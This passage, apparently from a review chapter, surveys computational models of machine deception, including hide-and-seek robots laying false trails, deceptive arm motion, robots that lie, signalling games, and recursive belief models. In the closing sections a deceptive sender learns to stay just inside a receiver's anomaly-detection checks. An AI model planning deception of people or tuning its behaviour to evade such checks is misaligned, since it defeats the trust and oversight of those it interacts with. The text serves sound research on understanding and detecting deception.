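where length runs from 0 to 1, accusation (the detective's predicted suspicion of the thief) runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and w sets how much the thief dislikes walking. The thief prefers paths with a low cost. With w at 0.7, the value that best fitted people's paths, suppose the direct route has length 0.2 and accusation 0.4, and a detour has length 0.4 and accusation −0.2. The direct route costs 0.26 and the detour 0.22, so the thief takes the detour. If the detour had length 0.5, it would cost 0.29 and the thief would go straight home.

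Teo and colleagues asked 50 people to draw a path for someone fetching a snack and another 50 to draw one for someone stealing it without getting caught. The second group's return paths were about two floor tiles longer on average, while their paths to the fridge, where no crumbs could fall, were about as long as the first group's. This is good evidence that people lengthen a path to change the evidence it leaves. The fitted model predicted a difference of 4.5 tiles, about twice as large, so people either accepted more suspicion than predicted or failed to find the best detours.

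### Ways to search

The formula defines the best signal but not how to find it. Wagner and Arkin assume a finite list of signals and check every one, a method called enumeration. This can't overlook the best signal on the list, and it is quick for their example. If heat, sound and tracks can each be absent or point to any of three corridors, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations to check. Wagner and Arkin leave open how a robot would learn to be deceitful, and note that someone could give it the list.

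Checking every possible signal becomes impractical when signals are long or continuous. There are far too many paths through a flat to check, for example, so Teo and colleagues sample 1,000 for each suspect. Sampling is simple and needs no special mathematical structure, but it can miss an effective path that few samples come near.

Gradient search starts from one signal and improves it in small steps. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa used it in *Deceptive robot motion* (2015) for a robot arm that reaches for one of two bottles while a person watches. They describe it as complementary to earlier methods such as Wagner and Arkin's, which choose among symbols instead of shaping a movement. The arm assumes that the observer expects efficient movement, so the observer judges each possible goal by how much effort the arm would have wasted if that were where it was going:

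P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−wasted effort)

Wasted effort is the effort spent so far plus the least effort needed to finish, minus the least effort needed from the start. Suppose reaching either bottle directly takes 10 units of effort. The arm has spent 6 units and needs at least 4 more to reach the decoy or 6 more to reach the real goal. It has wasted nothing if it is going for the decoy and 2 units if it is going for the real goal. The observer therefore gives the real goal a probability of e⁻² / (1 + e⁻²), or about 12 percent.

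The search starts with the predictable path and repeatedly bends it in the direction that most reduces the probability a viewer would assign to the right bottle, summed over the whole movement. Further terms keep the arm away from obstacles and limit how far the path can stray. The resulting path swings widely towards the wrong bottle, then turns late to the right one. When Dragan and colleagues asked six novices to draw deceptive paths, 67 percent of the drawings also exaggerated towards a decoy. Viewers found the computed path almost as deceptive as one by a professional animator.

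Gradient search can handle continuous movements, which cannot be listed one by one, but it needs an objective that changes smoothly, and it may stop at a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall. The version that Dragan and colleagues used also keeps paths smooth, which rules out abrupt changes of speed or direction. It therefore could not produce the animator's best path, in which the robot first lined itself up with the decoy and then advanced on it. The objective also measures the observer's beliefs rather than their actions. This is reasonable against an opponent who might react at any moment, but the objective, like the desired matrix, rewards changes of belief that do not affect anyone's actions. Later researchers applied gradient search to the explanations that accompany advice.

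Both methods, as described so far, choose a single signal or movement. Sequential planning is for cases in which one signal affects how the target will respond later. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) describes how the deceiver's present actions change the target's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and how the changed policy affects the deceiver's later payoffs.

Suppose the robot has to hide on two nights. Its payoff on the first night is 10 if it stays hidden and −10 if it is found, and the second night matters five times as much, with payoffs of 50 and −50. The soldier trusts tracks until they mislead him once, then ignores them. If the robot leaves false tracks on the first night, it gets 10, but the soldier guesses on the second night, when the robot's expected payoff is 16.7, for a total of 26.7. If it leaves no tracks on the first night and false tracks on the second, it can expect 3.3 and then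 50, for a total of 53.3. A robot that plans one night at a time would choose the worse option, because false tracks give the higher payoff on the first night.

The usual tool for such problems is a Markov decision process, which describes a situation as a series of states, actions and rewards and looks for the policy with the highest total reward. In the deceptive version that Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, build on, the reward at each step also depends on what the observer believes at that moment about the agent's real aim. The total is

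Σₜ γᵗ · L(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁, bₜ)

where L is the reward for moving from state sₜ to sₜ₊₁ by action aₜ while the observer holds belief bₜ, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent can't see the observer's beliefs while it is moving, and Cao and colleagues point out that someone usually has to design L by hand. Planning is also expensive. With 64 signals a night, there are about 10¹⁸ possible sequences over ten nights, so the agent has to learn or approximate a policy instead of listing sequences.

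Enumeration is hard to improve on when the deceiver is choosing from a short list of signals. Gradient search is better for signals that the deceiver can adjust by degrees, such as a movement. Planning is worth the extra effort only if the target will remember.

### From false tracks to spoken lies

Wagner later applied the same framework to speech. In his card-guessing game, the robot tells a person whether their guess is right, so it chooses between only two signals, "right" and "wrong", one of which is always a lie. The robot has no concept of lying; it compares the payoffs of the two statements and makes the one with the higher payoff. Wagner takes this as evidence that a machine can lie without an explicit idea of what a lie is.

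Different kinds of lie correspond to different payoffs. In Wagner's examples, a polite lie gives each party 10, where the truth would give each −10. A white lie also raises the listener's payoff from −10 to 10, but the speaker gets 0 either way. A bluff benefits the speaker at the listener's expense, but the speaker risks a penalty if the listener calls it.

The robot's choice then depends on whose payoff goes into the formula. Wagner calls this the robot's disposition and represents it by transforming the matrix before the robot chooses. An egoistic robot keeps its own payoffs, an altruistic one substitutes the listener's, a cooperative one adds the two together, and a competitive one subtracts the listener's from its own. The disposition changes U(a) but not the method of search. All but the competitive robot tell the polite lie; for the competitive robot, truth and lie tie at 0. With the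 white lie, the egoistic robot has no reason to prefer either statement, the altruistic and cooperative robots lie, and the competitive robot tells the truth because it leaves the listener worse off.

In the version of the game where the robot and the person wanted opposite things, an altruistic robot lied about every wrong guess, as the framework predicts. However, the published average scores for that condition are 10 points for the robot and −10 for the person, the reverse of what such lies should produce under the stated rules.

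The version with challenges adds the other half of the formula, a prediction of how this particular listener will respond. A lie is worth 10 − 40p, where p is the chance of a challenge, and the truth is worth −10. Wagner had people in green doctors' uniforms challenge 20 percent of the time and people in orange prisoners' uniforms challenge 80 percent of the time. On average, a lie is then worth 2 with the green group and −22 with the orange group, so the robot should lie to the first and tell the truth to the second.

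The agent did not know this at the start. In one condition, it built a model of each person during six rounds of play and used uniform colour to generalise to new people. In another, it modelled each person afresh, and in a third, it assumed a 50 percent chance of a challenge from everyone.

| What the robot learned | Lies to orange | Lies to green | Score over 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals and uniforms | 25% | 92% | −160 |
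| Individuals only | 50% | 92% | −220 |
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | −240 |

The scores fall in the order the formula predicts, and the robot saved points mainly by lying less to the people who were likely to catch it. The third condition is an odd benchmark, though, because at a 50 percent chance of a challenge, a lie and the truth are both worth −10, so that robot had no reason to lie every time. If half the rounds were with each group, as the percentages suggest, always lying and always telling the truth would both average −240, and a robot that knew both challenge rates would average −96. The robot that learned from uniforms closed a little over half of that gap in a single run of 24 rounds.

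Two possible statements make for an easy search. Most lies come in sizes, and Wagner left exaggeration, where the liar decides how far to depart from the truth, for later work. The model by Oey and colleagues covers it, because the sender can report any state of the world and a larger lie brings a larger reward but is less plausible. Suppose an exaggeration of e units earns e points if the listener accepts it and loses 5 points if the listener objects, and the chance of an objection is 10 percent for each unit. The expected gain is

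e(1 − 0.1e) − 5(0.1e) = 0.5e − 0.1e²

which is highest at e = 2.5. A moderate lie beats both the truth and a bold lie. Against a listener who is twice as likely to object, the gain becomes −0.2e², and the best signal the deceiver can find is the truth.

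## How accurate must its model of the target be?

A deceiver searches for a signal using P(a | s), the predicted chance that the target takes action a after signal s. If the prediction is poor, the deceiver can check every signal it has and still send a useless one. To predict well, it has to get five things about the target right. The table shows how an error in each could stop false tracks to the centre corridor from deceiving the target when the robot is hiding on the left.

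| What the robot must get right | Example of an error | What the soldier does |
|---|---|---|
| Available actions | The centre door is locked and the soldier has no key | Searches the left or the right |
| Senses | The soldier can't see the tracks | Picks a corridor at random |
| Beliefs | The soldier knows that the centre corridor is bricked up | Ignores the tracks |
| Goals | The soldier wants to avoid the robot | Stays out of the centre |
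| How the target chooses | The soldier sometimes acts against the evidence | Occasionally searches the left anyway |

Wagner and Arkin's "partner model" lists the target's actions, its payoffs, and features, such as height or hair colour, that let the robot recognise it again. A Bayesian network represents the target's beliefs. The target follows a fixed rule of always taking the action it expects to have the highest payoff.

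Suppose the target is a robot with a microphone but no camera, and that each diversion again subtracts 1 from the hider's payoff. Against a target that can see, false tracks to the centre corridor give the hider 9. This target doesn't detect them and picks a corridor at random, so the hider gets 3.3 − 1 = 2.3, less than the 3.3 it would get by doing nothing. A noise in the centre corridor would have given it 9. An error about the target's goals can do more damage. If the target is a soldier who wants to slip past the hider, tracks to the centre will lead the soldier to choose between the other two corridors, and so to run into the hider half the time instead of a third.

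The hider does not have to be certain, though. If q is the chance that the target can see, the tracks are worth 10q + 3.3(1 − q) − 1, which is better than doing nothing when q is above 0.15. A more accurate model helps the hider only if it would change which signal is best.

The same is true of the rule for choosing. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) points out that models of deception in cyber-physical security, which protects computer systems that control physical equipment, assume a perfectly rational attacker, even though the purpose of the deception is to make attackers err. One alternative is quantal response, in which better actions are more likely but never certain:

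P(a) ∝ exp(λ · V(a))

V(a) is the payoff the target expects from action a, and λ sets how closely its choices follow those payoffs. Against the observant soldier in the three-corridor building, one diversion was best. If λ is 0.1, one diversion is worth 4.3 points and two are worth 4.8, because stronger evidence makes a lapse by the soldier less likely. A robot that assumed the soldier was a perfect maximiser would lose only about half a point by making one diversion instead of two, but it would expect 9 points and get 4.3. Against people, the error may be larger. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) calls the value of decoy servers and documents against human attackers questionable, despite their promise in simulation, partly because biases affect how people adapt. One response is to fit models to records of human choices.

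### Eight kinds of seeker

Wagner and Arkin used a simulated game of hide-and-seek to test how much a deceiver benefits from knowing about its target. The seeker could have any combination of infrared, hearing and vision, which makes eight types, including one with no sensors. The hider picked one of three corridors at random and could create a false heat signature, sound or set of tracks in another. Before choosing, it asked zero to three questions, such as "Do you have an infrared sensor?", and the seeker always answered honestly. The answers stood in for what a real robot might learn by spotting a camera or a microphone on the seeker.

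The hider escaped in 78 percent of runs with no questions and in 95 percent with three. Chance would give it about 67 percent, so it had an advantage even when it knew nothing about the seeker's sensors. If the eight seeker types are equally likely, perfect knowledge would raise the rate only to 95.8 percent. The hider would fool seven types every time, but the eighth senses nothing and has to guess, so the average is (7 × 100 + 66.7) / 8.

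Wagner and Arkin report 30 runs for each number of questions, but that can't be the whole count, because 30 runs can't give an escape rate of 78 percent. Twenty-three escapes would be 77 percent and 24 would be 80. Thirty runs for each of the eight types, or 240 for each number of questions, would fit both reported percentages and the confidence intervals, which narrow from ±5 points to ±3. With only 30 runs, the interval around 78 percent would be about ±15 points.

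The simulation depends heavily on a limit that has nothing to do with knowledge. A hider that used all three diversions every time would reach 95.8 percent without asking anything, since any seeker with a working sensor would notice at least one. The 78 percent shows that the simulated hider used fewer, and probably only one. For a hider limited to one diversion, we can calculate what ideal use of the answers would achieve:

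| Questions asked | Ideal hider with one diversion | Simulated hider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.3% | 78% |
| 1 | 91.7% | roughly 75–85% |
| 2 | 95.8% | roughly 85–92% |
| 3 | 95.8% | 95% |

The two middle figures in the last column are inferred from the widths of the confidence intervals, assuming 240 runs. An ideal hider would gain nothing from asking the third question. If either of the first two answers is yes, it already knows a diversion that will work. If both are no, it should try the third diversion whatever the answer, because that diversion fails only against a seeker that nothing can fool. The simulated hider seems to have needed the third answer, so it probably did not make full use of the first two.

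Seekers with more sensors were generally easier to deceive. Wagner and Arkin describe them as more "sensitive" to the deception, but this is because the only evidence to sense in their game was false. A real robot gives off heat and noise, and a seeker with good sensors might find it that way. Wagner and Arkin knew that a high success rate may only reflect a weak target, so they did not compare their algorithm with a rival one and used the simulation to study what knowledge contributes.

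### A wrong prediction or a badly made signal?

In the simulation, the hider could go wrong by choosing a diversion that the seeker couldn't sense. In the 20 trials with physical robots, the hider got seven signals wrong, and five of those led the seeker to find it. In two of the five, it meant to knock over the red marker, which would have pointed to the centre, but missed every marker. In the other three, it accidentally knocked over a marker that revealed its real hiding place.

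The hider's predictions were good enough in the other 13 trials, although its model of the seeker was quite inaccurate. The two robots' records of their practice trips differed. For example, the hider had knocked over the red marker on every trip to the centre, and the seeker on only half of its trips there. The table shows which place is most likely according to each robot's records after four patterns of fallen markers, assuming that the three places were equally likely at the start and that the markers fall independently.

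| Markers knocked over | By the hider's records | By the seeker's records |
|---|---|---|
| Blue only | Left, 85% | Left, 100% |
| Red only | Centre, 85% | Centre, 94% |
| None | Right, 87% | Right, 53% |
| Red and green | Right, 100% | Centre, 100% |

The first three patterns typically resulted from trips to the left, centre and right. With no markers down, the hider would overestimate the seeker's confidence by 34 percentage points, but the seeker would still go to the right. The hider's model was accurate enough for the signals it meant to send, but with red and green both down, the hider would have been certain of the wrong answer.

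The test also favoured the model, because the two robots were of the same make and had learned in the same way. Even after thirteen successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in five.

The distinction matters for anyone trying to improve such a robot. Better information about the seeker could not have prevented any of the five failures, but better steering could have. The robot could also allow for its own clumsiness when it chooses a signal. If it intends signal s but may produce some other signal s′, the prediction it needs is

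P(a | intended s) = Σ P(s′ | intended s) · P(a | s′)

with the sum taken over every signal it might produce. A hider that aims for the red marker and misses everything sends the seeker to the right. That is disastrous if the hider is on the right, as it must have been in the two failures of this kind, and harmless if it is on the left. A robot that knew how it tended to fail would therefore have a reason to hide on the left when it feigned a trip to the centre.

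### Deception without an explicit model

Many deceivers, such as the camouflaged grasshopper, deceive without predicting anything, but the best colours for camouflage still depend on who is looking. Fennell, Talas and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing colour for camouflage and visibility using deep learning*, had people search for coloured targets in pictures of forest and desert, shown either in full colour or as a red–green colour-blind viewer would see them. They used neural networks to predict search times for colours they had not tested. In the forest, the best camouflage colours took about 0.77 seconds to find in full colour and 0.95 seconds in the colour-blind version. A tiger's orange coat looks conspicuous to us but green to deer, which can't reliably tell the two colours apart.

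Some animals change their signal to suit the target. *Feeling the heat* (Blumstein, 2007) describes the discovery that California ground squirrels warm their tails when they confront rattlesnakes, which sense infrared, but not when they confront gopher snakes, which don't. Rattlesnakes became more cautious when a robotic squirrel waved a heated tail. The discoverers speculated that the heat makes the squirrel seem larger. If so, the signal may be deceptive, but it may equally be an honest warning, since the squirrels do attack snakes. Either way, the squirrel matches its signal to the target's senses, which the simulated hider needed to ask questions to do.

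Wagner and Arkin reconcile such cases with their thesis by saying that a camouflaged animal has tacit knowledge of its target's perception. This makes the thesis hard to refute, because any successful deception can then count as proof of tacit knowledge. A more modest claim is easier to defend, namely that the signal has to fit the target, though something other than the deceiver may have made it fit.

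In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007), selection produced robots that deceived their competitors. Ten robots at a time looked for food in an arena that also contained poison, and each could switch on a blue light. Thirty numbers, the strengths of the connections between ten inputs and three outputs, determined everything a robot did, and none of them represented what another robot believed. When unrelated robots competed individually, they evolved to light up far from the food in all 20 repetitions of the experiment, and in 17 of those repetitions robots were still attracted to the light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that early robots lit up at random and crowded around the food, so approaching blue light helped robots find food, and that lighting up elsewhere later drew competitors away.

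The deception looks milder in a follow-up, *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009). The robots mainly evolved to stay dark near food, which is closer to hiding information than to giving false information. By the end, 61.5 percent never lit up near food. The light still carried a little information about where the food was, and robots remained weakly attracted to it.

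In *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior*, Shim and Arkin hand-coded a robot's deceptive behaviour, modelled on tree squirrels that visit empty caches instead of full ones when they notice a competitor. The robot patrols its real stores until it sees a rival, then visits empty sites chosen at random. If the robot stops at a site for long enough (more than three seconds in the physical trials), the rival takes the site to be a store. In 30 simulated runs per condition, the rival took an average of 10.4 minutes to raid a store when the robot deceived it and 7.7 minutes when it didn't. With physical robots and a three-minute limit, the rival succeeded in two of five runs with deception and all five without. With five minutes or more, it always succeeded.

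The trick gained time, but the comparison doesn't show that the false visits were responsible. The honest robot kept leading the rival to real stores. A robot that simply stopped patrolling when watched would also have avoided revealing their locations, and Shim and Arkin did not test one. In a sense, their rule also contains a model of the rival, because they knew how it would interpret a long stop, having programmed it themselves.

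### What an explicit model adds

The hide-and-seek simulation shows that information about the target helps a deceiver, but not that the deceiver needs an elaborate model to use it. A rule such as "find out which sensors the seeker has and use a diversion that matches" would do as well as any Bayesian network. Wagner and Arkin say their results link theory of mind to successful deception, but their evidence is weak because they varied only what the hider knew about the seeker's sensors, not what it knew about the seeker's beliefs or desires. Some later experiments with language models test the idea more directly by hiding or revealing a listener's beliefs.

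The clearest advantage of an explicit model is that it lets a deceiver adjust to a new target before acting. The simulated hider could switch from tracks to sound after one answer. Each repetition of Floreano and colleagues' experiment took 500,000 one-minute trials. In the follow-up, the information in the light took about 30 generations to fall from its peak. The squirrel robot can't adjust at all, so if its rival judged stores by some other sign, Shim and Arkin would have to write a new rule.

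With a model, an agent can also estimate the effect of an untried signal and recognise when no signal is worth sending, as with the seeker that has no sensors. A model also gives the designer something to adjust. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) model what observers will predict about an agent's destination. By tuning the method, they can produce different kinds of deceptive route while keeping limits on the agent's behaviour. For a robot that will only meet one familiar kind of rival, a fixed rule takes fewer resources and may work just as well.

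## What happens when the target expects deception?

In most of the tests so far, the target never asked why a signal was there, and Wagner and Arkin based their search for a signal on the assumption that it won't. A soldier who knows that the robot always lays a false trail can look for it somewhere other than where the trail leads.

Suppose a building has two corridors, and the robot hides in one at random and always lays tracks to the other. A soldier who knows this policy searches the corridor without tracks and finds the robot every time. The robot would do better to leave no tracks, since a soldier with no evidence finds it only half the time.

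A false trail reveals less when there are three corridors. The robot again hides at random and lays tracks to one of the two corridors it isn't in. The soldier rules out the corridor with the tracks, picks one of the other two, and finds the robot half the time. Without tracks, he would find it a third of the time. The trail helps him because he knows it is always false.

### How many trusting searchers are enough?

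A robot usually can't tell in advance how wary its searcher will be. Suppose that a share f of searchers take tracks at face value, and that the rest know the robot's policy and respond to it as well as anyone could. With three corridors, a robot that always lies escapes every face-value searcher and half of the others:

escape rate = f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2

The robot can instead leave uninformative tracks, which are equally likely to point to any corridor wherever it is. Both kinds of searcher then find the robot one time in three, so it escapes two thirds of the time. Always lying is better only if (1 + f)/2 is greater than 2/3, which requires more than one third of searchers to take the tracks at face value.

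| Share of face-value searchers | Escape rate, always lying | Escape rate, uninformative tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 66.7% |
| 20% | 60% | 66.7% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 75% | 66.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 66.7% |

The same calculation for n corridors gives a threshold of 1/n. With ten corridors, the robot should lie if more than one searcher in ten is trusting, because an informed searcher learns little from ruling out one corridor. If leaving false tracks lowers the robot's payoff, the threshold rises. With three corridors, payoffs of 10 and −10, and a deduction of 1 for leaving the tracks, the robot should lie only if more than 43 percent of searchers are trusting.

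Starting from a policy of always lying, the robot loses one point against face-value searchers and gains half a point against informed ones for each percentage point of true trails it adds. Adding truth therefore helps only if informed searchers are more than twice as numerous as face-value ones. This is the same threshold as before, with face-value searchers making up a third of the total. The robot should never tell the truth if their share is above a third, but if it is below a third, the robot should add truth until a third of its trails are true, at which point the trails carry no information.

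The informed searchers also benefit from the trusting ones. If half of all searchers are trusting, the robot lies every time, and the informed searchers catch it half the time instead of a third of the time.

### Cheap talk

Economists usually start with a target who knows the sender's policy. In a signalling game, the sender knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a signal, which the receiver observes before acting. In equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, and the receiver interprets each signal by applying Bayes's rule to the sender's actual strategy. Cheap talk is the special case in which messages don't directly affect either side's payoff.

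Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, this is the only kind of equilibrium (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*). Hide-and-seek is such a game if the robot loses nothing by leaving tracks. If every soldier knows the robot's policy, the robot can do no better than to leave tracks that don't reveal where it is hiding.

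*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that messages can carry information when the two sides' interests partly agree, because the sender can truthfully report a range. Suppose an adviser knows what share of a client's savings should go into a fund, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The adviser always wants the client to invest 0.1 more than is right. The client can't trust an exact figure, because the adviser would inflate it. But the adviser can truthfully say whether the right share is above or below 0.3, and the client then invests the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. If the right share is exactly 0.3, the adviser would like the client to invest 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, so he has no preference between them. He prefers 0.15 if the right share is lower and 0.65 if it is higher, so he reports honestly in both cases.

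If the adviser wants an extra b, the dividing line is at 0.5 − 2b. Once b reaches 0.25, there is no dividing line, and nothing he says is informative.

In these models, the receiver's beliefs can be wrong in a single case but must be right on average. For example, a client who hears "above 0.3" may estimate a number some way from the exact figure, but these errors cancel out over many cases. This result follows from the assumption that the receiver knows the sender's strategy, so it isn't evidence that real targets are hard to fool.

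Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, relaxed that assumption. He started from D-Day, when the Allies feinted at Calais and landed in Normandy, and asked how a free message could mislead an enemy who had good reason to distrust it. In his model, some players on each side may be less than fully rational. In some leading cases, rational players exploit them and are not fooled themselves. According to *Towards a theory of deception*, rational players gain in this way only if there are enough less rational players. Otherwise, everyone gets only the game's value, the average payoff that each side can guarantee itself. The corridor example follows the same pattern, with a threshold of one third.

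### Accurate averages, wrong conclusions

Even the trusting searchers may be reasoning correctly from what Ettinger and Jehiel call coarse knowledge, which is accurate only on average. *Towards a theory of deception* illustrates this with the popular belief that someone who looks you in the eye is probably not lying.

Suppose 40 percent of people are trustworthy and like making eye contact. The other 60 percent are manipulative and slightly dislike it, so they make the effort only when they want something, which is in 20 percent of encounters. Over all encounters, eye contact is therefore good evidence of trustworthiness. An observer who knows only the averages calculates a probability of

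0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.77

But when somebody wants something, everyone makes eye contact, and the probability that the person is not manipulative is still 0.4. An observer who bases their estimate on all encounters, and needs to be 60 percent sure before cooperating, will cooperate and be exploited. The deception works only while somebody wants something in no more than 44 percent of encounters. Above that, manipulative people would make eye contact so often that the observer's estimate would fall below 60 percent.

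A soldier could trust tracks because years of patrols have taught him that they nearly always lead to whoever made them. He would be right about tracks in general but wrong about those left by a robot that is hiding from him.

In this theory, a false belief can last indefinitely, because more experience of the same kind only confirms the average. The target needs more detailed records to correct it. The error also increases the target's losses. In the two-round game described earlier, the second player could have kept the expected loss to 70/9, or about 7.8, by choosing at random between A and B in the right proportions. With coarse knowledge, that player loses 10 on average, and 12 to a calculating opponent.

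Psychologists call the underlying bias the fundamental attribution error, a tendency to attribute behaviour to a person's character and underrate the situation. The theory's weak point is that the economist chooses how the target groups situations, and with enough freedom could explain almost any mistake by choosing a suitable grouping. *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) lists explaining where the groupings come from as one possible next step.

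### Announcing the policy in advance

A sender can also influence a receiver who knows exactly what the sender is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full result.

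If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 out of 100 defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60. She knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation this way, but she can't do better by ignoring it. She judges 70 of the 100 defendants correctly, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without any evidence.

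The judge has no false belief about the odds, because half of the people she convicts are guilty. Bayes's rule restricts the prosecutor only in that the judge's beliefs after the evidence must average out to her belief before it. Here, 60 percent of cases end with a 50 percent probability of guilt and 40 percent with a probability of 0, which averages to the original 30 percent.

This kind of persuasion would not help the hiding robot. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender should reveal nothing if its payoff is a concave function of the receiver's belief, which means that spreading the belief out around its average never raises the expected payoff. An informed soldier searches the likeliest corridor, so the robot escapes with a probability of 1 minus the highest probability that the soldier gives to any corridor. This function is concave and highest when all three corridors are equally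 likely, so a robot that had to announce its policy would choose to leave tracks that reveal nothing about where it is hiding.

The prosecutor's success also depends on being unable to change the investigation's result afterwards. *Bayesian Persuasion* assumes that he can't, while *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies senders who can sometimes replace the official report with a message they prefer. Suppose the prosecutor can replace the result with an incriminating one in a certain share of cases, chosen at random, and the judge knows the share. If the share is at most 3/7 (about 43 percent), the conviction rate stays the same, because the prosecutor can make the official investigation more accurate to compensate, so that three in seven innocent defendants are still incriminated overall. Above that share, incriminating reports are too weak as evidence, and the judge acquits everyone.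 The prosecutor would therefore get no convictions if he could always lie, so he has a reason to want an auditor or a law that restrains him.

### Minds that model other minds

A cleverer robot could reason about how the wary soldier reasons about it. Researchers often describe such chains of reasoning with an interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP. In an ordinary POMDP, the agent can't see the true state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state. In an I-POMDP, the possible states also include what other agents want and believe, and sometimes what they believe about the first agent.

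The chain of agents modelling each other has to stop somewhere. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) numbers the levels from −1. An agent at level −1 doesn't model other agents and treats their actions as part of the environment. An agent at level 0 assumes that others are at level −1, an agent at level 1 assumes that they are at level 0, and so on. No agent can represent one above its own level, because a model of a deeper reasoner would have to contain a model of the agent itself. A level-0 target can therefore be uncertain about many things, but it doesn't consider the possibility that someone is manipulating its beliefs.

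One simulated game shows how each level exploits the one below. The game is zero-sum and lasts 12 rounds. One player knows which of two payoff tables is in force, and the other has to infer it from the first player's moves, because the payoffs stay hidden until the end. An informed player at level −1 reveals the table by playing the row that looks best in it. A level-1 player imitates the behaviour that would be natural under the other table, so a level-0 opponent picks the wrong column and loses 4 in a typical round. A level-2 opponent recognises the imitation and picks a column that wins it 2. The level-1 player cannot model an opponent that recognises its bluff, just as the level-0 opponent cannot model a bluffer, so it treats its losses as random slips by a gullible opponent and keeps bluffing.

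Deception with more players, and with actions that only some of them see, requires a further step. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, built a game in which four blue soldiers try to drag a general to safety, one red soldier tries to find and kill the general, and one green player harvests trees. Blue and green players can't see anyone else's team. In half of the training runs, the red player earned a bonus for actions that would make others doubt its true role. The bonus is −log ρ, where

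ρ = P(action | true role) / Σ P(role) · P(action | role)

A blue player who knows only the team sizes gives any other player a 20 percent chance of being red. If a red player takes an action that red players would take 60 percent of the time and others 10 percent of the time, ρ is 3, the blue player's suspicion rises to 60 percent, and the red player receives a penalty of 1.1. If red players would take the action 10 percent of the time and others 30 percent, suspicion falls to about 8 percent and the red player receives a reward of 0.96. To estimate these numbers, the red player has to predict what the blue player thinks the red player can see. Shooting towards the general, for example, is incriminating only if the blue player believes that the shooter knows the general is there.

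Blue players gave an average probability of 0.707 to other players' true roles when they faced red players trained without the bonus, and 0.617 when they faced deceptive ones. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player who goes by team sizes alone would average 0.659, so watching the game may have made blue players less accurate against deceptive opponents than not watching it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because there were only four training runs of each kind and the margins of error are 0.07 and 0.08.

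Confusing the blue team also helped the red player only a little. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, where a loss counts −10 and a win 10, and the improvement appeared only at the end of training. As with the desired matrix, the bonus rewarded changing beliefs rather than winning. Red players without the bonus did not learn to hide their role, but green players learned to hide theirs without being rewarded for it. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red players posing as green had made the blue team hostile to anyone who looked green.

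### Noticing what the model can't explain

A target that can't understand a deception may still notice that something is wrong. The ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph) is based on this idea. Alon and colleagues tested it mainly in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in multiples of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

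The level-0 receiver distinguishes two kinds of level −1 sender. A random sender makes every offer equally often and doesn't react to refusals, so refusing is pointless. A threshold sender starts with offers close to zero and raises them after each refusal, up to a limit that depends on how much it aims to keep, so the receiver should refuse until the offers stop improving.

A level-1 sender exploits this by posing as a random one. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would hardly ever make. Once the receiver concludes that the sender is random, it accepts any offer, and the sender sharply lowers its offers. On average, the sender keeps between 40 and 70 percent more than the receiver expects. The receiver never detects the deception, because a random sender is as likely to produce a particular string of low offers as any other string of the same length. The receiver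 also can't conclude that all its explanations are wrong, because Bayes's rule only compares the ones it has considered.

The ℵ-IPOMDP adds two checks for detecting a sender outside the receiver's model. One compares the pattern of offers with simulated patterns from each known kind of sender, using the file compressor gzip, which shrinks repetitive sequences more than varied ones. A long run of identical low offers compresses too well to be random. The other compares the receiver's total earnings with the range it would expect from each kind of sender. Once every known kind has failed a check, the receiver concludes that it faces something outside its model and refuses all further offers. In the game with two payoff tables, the outmatched player instead switches to the move with the least bad worst case. The level-2 opponent then stops exploiting it, and both end up with 0.

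The level-1 sender knows about the checks and can predict when it will fail them, so it varies its offers and makes more generous ones. In the simulations that Alon and colleagues show, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent.

How well the receiver's checks protect it depends on what the sender wants. In the experiments, each sender valued only what it kept above a threshold of either 0.1 or 0.5 of each unit. Under most settings of the checks, the high-threshold sender gave up on the deception and avoided the game. The low-threshold sender kept posing as random, stayed just within the statistical limits for as long as it gained from doing so, and then accepted the refusals that ended the game. Under some settings, the receiver earned less than half of what it would have earned with no protection.

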